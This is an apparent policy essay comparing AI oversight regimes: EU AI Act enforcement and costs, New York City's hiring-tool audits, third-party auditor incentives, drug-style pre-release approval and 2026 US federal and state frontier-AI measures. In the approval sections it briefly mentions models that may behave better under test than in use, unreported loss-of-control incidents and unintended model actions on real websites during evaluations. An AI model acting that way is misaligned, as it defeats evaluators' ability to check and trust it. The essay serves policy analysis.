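The AI Office's enforcement powers over these models started on 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The Office can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The powers are four months old, so there is little record to judge them by.

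The July 2026 regulation widened the AI Office's role further. If one company makes both a general-purpose model and a hiring tool based on it, the AI Office, rather than a national authority, now supervises the tool. The Office can enter the company's EU premises, copy records and question staff. This makes sense because the same experts can examine the model and the tool, but it gives one office a great deal of work.

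### What compliance costs

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Checking compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500. The maker would therefore pay between 5% and 9% of the system's value. Its customer would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

These figures depend heavily on how much testing and documentation a company would do anyway. The study commissioned for the proposal estimated a cost of about €29,000 per system, including human oversight, for a company that was not already doing any of the required work. A company without a quality management system would also pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Large firms can spread that cost over more products than start-ups, which may have only one.

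Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the Commission a more recent and higher estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra costs per system for certain high-risk systems. That would be 14% to 24% of the value of the €170,000 system, though the two estimates may not count the same costs.

Whether this is expensive depends on how many people the system affects. Even €40,400 comes to about four cents per applicant for a hiring tool that ranks a million people, but about €8 per applicant for a specialist tool that ranks 5,000.

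### Objections to the Act

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the July 2026 changes were "more cosmetic than real" and mainly gave the EU more time. The changes did extend simplified paperwork and lower maximum fines to more companies, and they let the Commission limit some of the Act's duties for products whose own safety laws already give equivalent protection. But the maker of a hiring tool must still meet almost all the same requirements, only later, so Raposo's description of the changes seems largely fair for that kind of company. This doesn't show that the requirements are excessive, and nobody can measure their benefits before they apply.

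The list of high-risk uses is also rigid. It includes a tool that ranks applicants for a weekend bar job, but not one that ranks prospective tenants for a private landlord, unless that tool evaluates their creditworthiness. The Commission can add and remove uses without a new law, but it can add them only within the eight existing areas, and only if the risk is at least as great as that of uses already listed. Tenant screening might fit under essential services. A companion chatbot fits none of the areas, so the EU would probably need new legislation to make it high-risk.

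Critics of self-assessment make the opposite complaint, that the Act requires too little. A company that wants to sell its hiring tool has an interest in finding that the tool complies. New York City, by contrast, requires an independent audit of such tools. The Commission has the power to require notified bodies for hiring and the other listed uses, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether the bodies have enough capacity. It would have little evidence of how well self-assessment works, since no company has yet had to carry one out under the Act. Inspections could provide some, but only if national authorities have the staff to open the files and test the tools themselves.

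Another objection is that private standards bodies would be settling questions about rights. The seemingly technical choice between a ratio of 0.75 and one of 0.9 for the hiring tool determines how much worse women may do before the company has to act. Industry can afford to send experts to years of committee meetings more easily than a charity or a trade union can. The Act addresses this by calling for balanced representation in standards work. It also lets the Commission write its own specifications if a standard does too little for fundamental rights, and representatives of the member states must then examine them. This is a reasonable safeguard if the Commission is willing to use it. But rejecting or delaying a standard doesn't by itself give the decision to elected politicians, and each company chooses its own threshold until somebody sets a common one.

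## New York City's hiring-tool audits and the problem of who pays the auditor

New York City requires employers that use hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, whereas the EU will let a tool's maker assess its own product. The city enacted this requirement in 2021 as Local Law 144 and has applied it since July 2023. It was the first place in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial software.

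### What the law requires

The law covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion, if it uses machine learning or similar methods and "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits that last condition to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

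Suppose a retailer bases 40% of its decision on the tool's ranking, 35% on an interview and 25% on references. The law covers the tool. If the retailer swaps the weights of the ranking and the interview, the law no longer covers it, even though the software and applicants are the same.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the employer or the vendor can choose the auditor and pay the fee.

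The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, giving the date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. It doesn't have to offer them another way to be assessed.

Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. In *Null Compliance*, a study of the law's first months, Wright and colleagues (2024) put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. They point out that the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per job posting or per applicant, so the true maximum is unclear.

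The audit has no failing score. An employer could publish very unequal results and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

### The impact ratio

The main result of an audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The table shows five of the 14 groups in a worked example from the department's rule.

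| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| White women | 385 | 197 | 51.2% | 0.98 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

The tool selected 95 of 226 Black men, or 42.0%. Dividing this by the 52.2% for white men gives 0.81. Auditors must also calculate the ratio for sex and race separately. The ratio for all women compared with all men is 0.98, which does not show the lower figure for Black men.

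American federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Only the last group in the table falls below 0.8, and it has only 17 applicants, so its ratio means little. If the tool had selected one more of these women, their ratio would have been 0.90. The group also makes up less than 2% of the data, and the auditor may leave out any group that small. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups.

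The ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees. Choosing applicants by lottery would give every large group a ratio close to 1. The audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool could reject most disabled or older applicants without affecting the result.

The impact ratio also doesn't always reflect how an employer uses the tool. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

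Missing data can change the result too. The calculation in the department's example leaves out 250 people the tool assessed, because their sex or race was unknown. The ratio for all Black applicants is 0.84, but it would fall just below 0.80 if 60 of the 250 were Black and the tool selected 15 of them. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed 116 published audits and showed that missing data could often hide a violation of the four-fifths rule in this way.

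A vendor can also pool records from several employers for a single audit, and an employer may post the result if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The published ratio may then be a poor guide to what happened at a particular employer. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules also let auditors exclude some historical data, such as certain periods, if they disclose it. The rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

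### What an employer's silence means

In autumn 2023 Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to look for audits as if they were applying for jobs. The students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had posted both.

The sample came mainly from companies that hire graduates of Cornell University, so it represents professional jobs better than shop or warehouse jobs. Some of the employers had no openings in the city at the time, but the study found only 14 audits among the 267 that did.

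It would be natural to conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, but the study can't show that. An employer may have posted nothing because it:

- uses no such tool;
- doesn't know about the law;
- has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool;
- is still looking for an auditor;
- has an audit but is keeping it private;
- notifies candidates by email or post;
- has put the documents where nobody can find them.

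Some missing reports are legal and others aren't, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The 18 reports would mean full compliance if only 18 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but a rate of 9% if 200 did. Each employer decides whether the law covers its tools, and it can base that decision on how much weight its recruiters give to a score, which nobody outside the company can see. Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers contacted them, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

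The published results may also be unusually favourable. Of 386 impact ratios in the reports, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024), said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that threshold. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool.

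Employers have a good reason to keep a bad audit result private, because publishing it could give a rejected applicant evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost far more than the city's fine. The law therefore puts the most pressure to publish on employers whose tools look fair, since they have the least to lose.

Wright and colleagues suggest covering any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result. They also suggest collecting audits in one place. Both changes seem sensible, since the first would remove most of the employer's discretion and the second would make a missing audit easier to notice.

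The law may still have done some good. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Whether that reduced discrimination depends on how fairly its recruiters choose candidates without the tools, and the law doesn't require anyone to measure that.

### The state's review of enforcement

The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found this system "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025.

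The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the staff made 12 test calls and that the department received only two complaints in two years.

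The low number of complaints is very weak evidence of how well employers complied with the law. A rejected applicant who finds no audit online can't know whether the employer needed one, and even a determined applicant might not have reached the right office.

The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. A demonstration could help with the problem of discretion by showing officials how recruiters use the score. DLA Piper expects these changes to lead to stricter enforcement, although law firms may have an interest in predicting this because they sell advice on how to prepare for it.

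In 2026 the city also passed *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, which orders research into how such tools affect employees but doesn't change the audits. Illinois, by contrast, has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions since 1 January 2026, as well as requiring notice, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). New York City's audit law only requires employers to report discriminatory outcomes.

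### The Gujarat experiment

Better enforcement would produce more audits, but it wouldn't necessarily make auditors honest. An auditor who reports bad results may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. New York's audits have no official pass mark, which reduces the temptation to falsify them, but employers have reason to treat an impact ratio of 0.8 as one. Wright and colleagues couldn't determine whether any of the published figures were wrong.

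The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial, conducted with the regulator, that covered 473 plants.

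About half the plants kept the old system, in which they chose and paid the auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. The low price alone suggested that some auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

The researchers changed four things for the other plants:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
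2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
4. In the second year they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

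Near the end of the trial, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system and found that the ordinary audits were unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-check readings.

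Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 80%, to roughly 5%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest firms.

The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30. This result is less secure than the one on false reports, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system affect the average. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. The reduction came mostly from water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

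Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the penalties. The regulator usually threatened to close plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, or cut off their electricity, but rarely did so to plants slightly over the limit. The worst polluters therefore had the most to fear from an honest audit, and they made the largest reductions.

The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. The accuracy payments probably helped, since the pollution levels in auditors' reports jumped when the payments began in the second year, but this comparison wasn't randomised. The researchers doubt that the parts would work well alone. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still write a false report. Back-checks alone would leave plants free to look for a lenient auditor.

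Two years may also be too short to reveal how people adapt. Auditors and back-checkers could eventually start to collude, for example.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants with industrial-grade silicone instead of medical-grade gel. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP's implants before they left the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015).

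The implants carried a European safety certificate. PIP had hired the German company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports that TÜV Rheinland maintained its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves.

Courts disagreed about whether that was enough. A French court found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeals court overturned the ruling in 2015. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to test devices or make surprise visits, but had to act if they saw evidence of a problem. In other French proceedings, the Paris Court of Appeal dismissed many of the claims against the company in May 2021, including those of women who had received their implants before September 2006, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris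 Court of Appeal* (2021).

PIP chose and paid its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, but the case doesn't prove that the money made TÜV Rheinland lenient. The narrow inspection is enough to explain the approval, because a certifier who checks only procedures can honestly approve a company that uses a different material from the one in its documents. Mezher (2017), in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*, writes that the case heavily influenced the EU's revised rules for medical devices. Those rules now require surprise visits at least once every five years.

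An AI auditor could make the same mistake by reviewing a developer's safety policies and test reports without testing the model. Notified bodies under the EU AI Act can at least examine the model itself as a last resort.

### What carries over to AI audits

AI auditors very likely face the same conflict of interest as pollution auditors, since both have a reason to be lenient if they want next year's contract. Boeing employees who certified their own employer's aircraft faced an even stronger conflict. Duflo and colleagues believe the problem exists in every market for outside audits, although they caution that their results may not apply to other industries.

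New York could copy most of the Gujarat system by collecting a fee from employers, assigning auditors at random and paying a second team to recalculate a fifth of the impact ratios. Back-checks would arguably be easier than in Gujarat, because last year's applicant records, unlike a factory's emissions, don't change between visits. The second team would also have to check that the employer hadn't left out any records.

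This would make the published figures more reliable, but it wouldn't get employers who publish nothing to start. In Gujarat about 30% of plants failed to submit an audit, and the new system didn't significantly change that. More honest audits might not change employers' behaviour much either. The dirtiest plants had reason to clean up because the regulator could shut them down, whereas Local Law 144 has no penalty for a bad ratio.

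The main obstacle for general-purpose AI models is that auditors often have no agreed quantity to check. Suppose one team reports that a model gives usable help with a weapon in 2% of attempts, and a second team gets 10%. The first team may have been lenient, or the second may have been better at writing prompts, so a regulator couldn't fairly punish the first team for the difference. Paying auditors to agree with each other could also discourage them from looking for new problems.

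A regulator could get around this by fixing the prompts, settings and scoring in advance. Back-checks would then show whether the auditor ran the test honestly, but not whether the test predicts harm. Agreeing on such a procedure could also be hard. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on auditing whole AI systems rather than just the model. About two-thirds proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one, and the review found no settled meaning of "audit". Proposals for standard levels of AI audit are meant to fill that gap.

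Random assignment also needs enough auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, while few organisations can evaluate the most capable AI models. An auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems, so changing auditors every year could waste much of that work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

A regulator could choose and pay AI auditors centrally before there is agreement on what they should measure. But the Gujarat trial did not test central assignment and payment without back-checks, so there is no direct evidence that these two changes would be enough on their own.

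## Drug-style approval before release of frontier models

If an auditor in New York finds that a hiring tool is badly biased, the employer may keep using it. Supporters of an "FDA for AI" want a regulator that can block a model's release. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would have to run the tests the regulator required, hand over the results and wait for permission. The AI critic Gary Marcus suggested such an agency to Congress in 2023. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in the same period, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

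Comparisons with the FDA can be vague because the agency not only approves drugs but also inspects factories, regulates advertising and collects reports of side effects. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) identify the core of drug review as approval regulation, which combines required testing with a veto.

### Why a veto leads to more testing

A regulator could have the power to require tests, the power to refuse release, or both. If it can only require tests, a company may publish a worrying result and release the model anyway. If it can only refuse release, it has little evidence on which to base its decision. With both powers, the regulator has a reason to check how the company ran each test, and the company has a reason to follow the regulator's methods.

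The veto also changes how much testing is worth doing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous. It has a test that every safe model passes and that half of all dangerous models fail. If the model passes once, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 5.3%. Further passes reduce it to 2.7%, 1.4% and 0.7%. A developer that accepts any risk below 5% will stop after two tests, but it has to run four if a regulator refuses any model above 1%.

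The regulator will probably set the stricter limit because the company keeps the profits from a release but bears only part of the harm. The extra tests may cost more than the model is worth, in which case the company drops it. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of drug approval comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision. The calculation also assumes that each test can catch what the others missed, and four tests that all miss the same problems would be little better than one.

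Drug companies also need the regulator's goodwill for their next product, even when business is good, because they make more money from new drugs than from old ones. AI developers could have at least as strong an incentive to keep that goodwill, because their models go out of date much faster than drugs do.

### The conditions behind drug approval

Carpenter and Ezell found that drug approval depends on six conditions: an identifiable product, identifiable firms, measurable risks, observable testing, observable development and a suitable industry structure. They concluded in 2024 that frontier AI might not yet meet these conditions, but that this could change.

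Frontier developers are easy to identify. There are roughly five, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), so a regulator can watch them much more closely than it could watch thousands of companies. Cheaper training methods could increase the number. Many more companies adapt frontier models and build products on them, and they usually know less about the models than the developers do.

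The rest of the AI industry's structure is less favourable to drug-style approval. The FDA gets a lot of help from doctors, who decide which patients receive a drug, and from insurers, who generally pay only for recognised treatments. AI has no established profession that controls who uses a model and for what. Government supervision of AI is also thin compared with that of banking, where American agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022.

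Outsiders can partly observe the development of a frontier model, because training takes so much computing power that the owner of the data centre could notice and report it. It is harder to see what a company does with the model afterwards, since its staff can use it for months before customers hear of it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups complained in a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders that companies had not been fully open about "loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". The groups were campaigning for regulation, but there is a real gap in what outsiders can see.

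Identifying the product is harder than identifying the company. A molecule is the same in the trial and in the pharmacy, so researchers can combine results from thousands of patients. But a developer can change a model by training it further, and a customer can change what it does by connecting it to new tools. Requiring approval for every change would give the regulator far too many applications, while requiring it for none would let a company turn an approved model into a dangerous one without another test. A change-control plan like those for medical devices could cover routine updates, but not unplanned new abilities.

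A regulator would also struggle to observe the testing. A company must notify the FDA before it tries a new drug on people, and the trial involves hospitals and outside statisticians. An AI company can run an evaluation overnight on its own computers. If a model has a 50% chance of passing, the company can run it five times and have a 97% chance of at least one pass to show the regulator. Some evaluations already involve the government, but companies take part by agreement. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* describes pre-deployment evaluations by developers in partnership with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing centre.

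Even the FDA can't always get companies to finish the studies they promised once it has approved their drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 further studies and had completed 26 of them five years later. This suggests that a regulator should get the most important evidence before it approves a product.

Frontier AI is furthest from meeting the condition that risk be measurable. Drug regulators have known for decades that new medicines can damage the liver, and they know how to detect the damage. If none of 3,000 trial patients suffers liver failure, the rule used for aircraft testing puts the upper limit on the rate at about one case in 1,000. A regulator worried that a model will help cause a disaster has no such sample, and may not have thought of how the disaster would happen. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests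 that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in use.

*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a June 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, supported licensing private testers but conceded that researchers "still can't say when we've tested enough to call a system safe".

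In some areas of medicine, the FDA approves most or all new drugs on surrogate endpoints, indirect measures such as tumour shrinkage that researchers can assess sooner than survival. A test of how well a model finds flaws in software might similarly stand in for the risk of cyberattacks. But cancer researchers can check whether patients whose tumours shrank lived longer. AI regulators would need comparable evidence that models scoring higher on such tests go on to cause more harm, and they don't have it yet.

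### A scheme based on aircraft certification

*Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval and sets out a detailed plan, based mainly on how the FAA approves aircraft designs. It gives three reasons for approval: there are few frontier models, companies develop them in a fairly standard sequence, and without approval officials know much less about them than the companies do. The plan would apply to any model whose training will use more than a set amount of computation.

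1. Before training, the developer describes the model, gives a timetable and estimates how its capabilities will grow. The regulator authorises training once it has verified the agreed safety and security measures.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, it lists the specific requirements for release. The developer plans an experiment to demonstrate each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
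4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a "deployment card" that states how the company may release it and what the company must do afterwards.

A regulator might require that the model can't help a beginner make a dangerous virus. The developer could propose a trial in which some volunteers plan the work with the model and others without it. The regulator would need to decide beforehand how large a difference between the groups would lead it to refuse approval, and whether planning on paper is a good enough substitute for laboratory work.

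*Certified Safe* relies partly on aviation's safety record, which it puts at two deaths in American commercial flying since 2010. That count predates the midair collision near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people. The record was still very good, but aviation authorities achieved it with methods that often don't work on trained networks. A regulator could copy every stage of the FAA's procedure and still lack a reliable experiment for the third.

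The proposal lists specifying the requirements and designing reliable experiments among its five main challenges. It therefore differs from Carpenter and Ezell less on what the obstacles are than on how soon research could overcome them. Until then, the regulator would have to decide what to do when no experiment can show that a model meets a requirement. If it insisted on proof, it might reject every frontier model, but if it didn't, "certified safe" would mean only that a model had passed the available tests.

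### Objections and replies

Rick Korzekwa of the research group AI Impacts objected in 2023 that harm can arise before a model's release. A failed drug can sit on a shelf harmlessly, but a thief can copy an unreleased model, and its developer can use it internally. Testing can also do harm. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

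*Certified Safe* argues that regulation should begin before training. This would let a regulator require protection against theft, but the regulator would have to make its first decision without a model to test, and developers can't always predict which abilities a model will gain. The plan partly addresses this by testing checkpoints, which are saved versions of a partly trained model. A regulator would also need authority over internal use, because a company might get much of a model's value without selling it.

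Delaying a release also has drawbacks. If a company releases a new model every four months, a 30-day review takes up a quarter of the time before the next model. The public would wait longer for any benefits, such as help with medical research or fixing insecure software. Officials may also be too cautious, since people will blame them for a disaster they allowed but rarely notice a benefit they postponed. Supporters can reply that the regulator could do much of its work alongside the company's own tests and allow a limited release while it finished. Carpenter and Ezell add that a regulator shouldn't impose the strictest rule just because somebody can imagine a terrible outcome.

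Approval could also protect large companies from competition, because they can more easily afford the tests and the staff to deal with officials. A high computing threshold would reduce this problem. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models at over $100 million in 2024, and a company that can pay that can probably pay for tests. The threshold wouldn't help a small company that had to seek approval for a modified version of someone else's model. Established companies may also have an advantage if the regulator trusts them. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a good reputation can improve a company's chances of approval and shorten the wait.

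The free-speech objection to requiring approval is mainly American. US courts are very suspicious of laws that require the government's permission before publication, and some have treated computer code as speech. It is unsettled how far this protects AI models. The government would have a stronger case if it refused models for measured abilities, such as breaking into computers, rather than for the opinions in their answers. Clear procedures would also help, while secret criteria would make an approval system harder to defend. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required quick decisions, prompt access to a court and a burden of proof on the censor.

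### American release controls in 2026

Congress considered compulsory testing before 2026. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would have made developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy before release. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the Trump administration spent months dismissing the national security risks. Its position changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities.

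At the start of June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan stressed in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that participation was voluntary. The order also disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

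According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare argues that these actions amount to a licensing system in practice.

A developer that has watched a competitor lose its two best products for 19 days has a strong reason to volunteer for review and agree to requests. The two companies' cases differ because Anthropic had to withdraw models it had already released, which is closer to a recall, while OpenAI's limited release resembles a conditional approval. Export controls are an odd tool for protecting American users from unsafe models, because governments use them to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers.

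Little is known about the criteria for approval. The new concern about cyber capabilities suggests that officials look for them, but there is no public list of required tests or pass marks. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* criticises the administration for regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". In November 2026 The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials were still refusing to give details.

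Secrecy weakens the main advantage of a veto. In the earlier example, the developer ran two more tests because it knew that the limit was 1%. A company that doesn't know the limit, or which risks count, can't tell which tests would help. It might test more widely to be safe, or it might focus on building good relations with officials. Outsiders also can't check whether the government treats competitors alike. Some secrecy may be justified, since a published test of cyberattack skills could help attackers. But the government could publish the risk categories, the deadlines and the grounds for refusal without publishing the test itself.

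The government's current powers may be stronger than those in some proposed laws. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) writes that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would give federal controls a clearer legal basis. None has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

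| Bill | Who tests | Who may block a model | What a company needs before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised version) | Independent verification organisations | The government | No approval, and no binding federal safety standards to meet |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, by withholding approval | Approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | A model that meets government safety standards |

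The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, most closely resembles drug approval. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Its main difference from the FRONTIER Act is what happens if officials do nothing. The model would stay unreleased under the MONITOR Act, whereas the company could release it under the FRONTIER Act. American drug law once worked more like the FRONTIER Act. A 1938 law, passed after a poisonous medicine killed over 100 people, gave the FDA 60 days to refuse a new drug, after which the company could sell it. Congress did not require the FDA's explicit approval until 1962.

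Obernolte and Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July 2026, but Obernolte did not formally join Trahan's later revision. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026), the July version would have required developers to report serious safety incidents and to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks by the time they released it. The largest developers would also have had to report catastrophic risks from internal use. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, an official could also have suspended a model's development or deployment. The July version would have overridden new state laws on subjects such as outside audits and incident reports.

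The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, goes furthest in dealing with harm before release. Evaluators would test models both before companies used them internally and before public release. CAISI could also make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. The FDA has no comparable power to slow the discovery of drugs. Developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, which would give them a reason to look for dangers that the official tests missed.

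The choice of tester matters because the science is immature. The Washington Examiner piece argues for licensing private verifiers, which it says would attract money and talent to a field that needs both. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* instead proposes that the government start by doing the testing itself, because a private market doesn't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testing could be faster and more independent while there are so few developers. The Gujarat trial supports the concern about independence, but a regulator could also address it by assigning and paying private verifiers itself.

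Either arrangement needs a capable agency. In its comments on an earlier framework, the Institute for Security and Technology warned that an approval requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with releases. The essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill created the official responsible for licensing verifiers in a single line of its definitions section. Understaffing would cause long queues under the MONITOR Act, while the FRONTIER Act would let through models that nobody in government had examined properly.

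Hashim and colleagues give a starting date only for the SAFE AI Act, and they consider that date the bill's biggest problem. Companies wouldn't have to meet most of its requirements until 18 months after it became law, which would be December 2028 if the president signed it in June 2027. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would begin almost immediately. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says this power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". For the first 18 months, however, the Secretary might have to judge that danger without the evaluators and standards the bill is meant to provide.

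## State laws on frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois

While Congress debates whether a regulator should be able to block a model, three states have already passed laws on frontier developers. California's took effect in 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. None of the laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Each developer writes and publishes its own safety rules, and the state can fine a large developer that breaks them.

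California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice and, in September 2025, signed a narrower law, SB 53. In its analysis of that bill, the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

### What SB 53 requires

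*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's unofficial copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of the statute's duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

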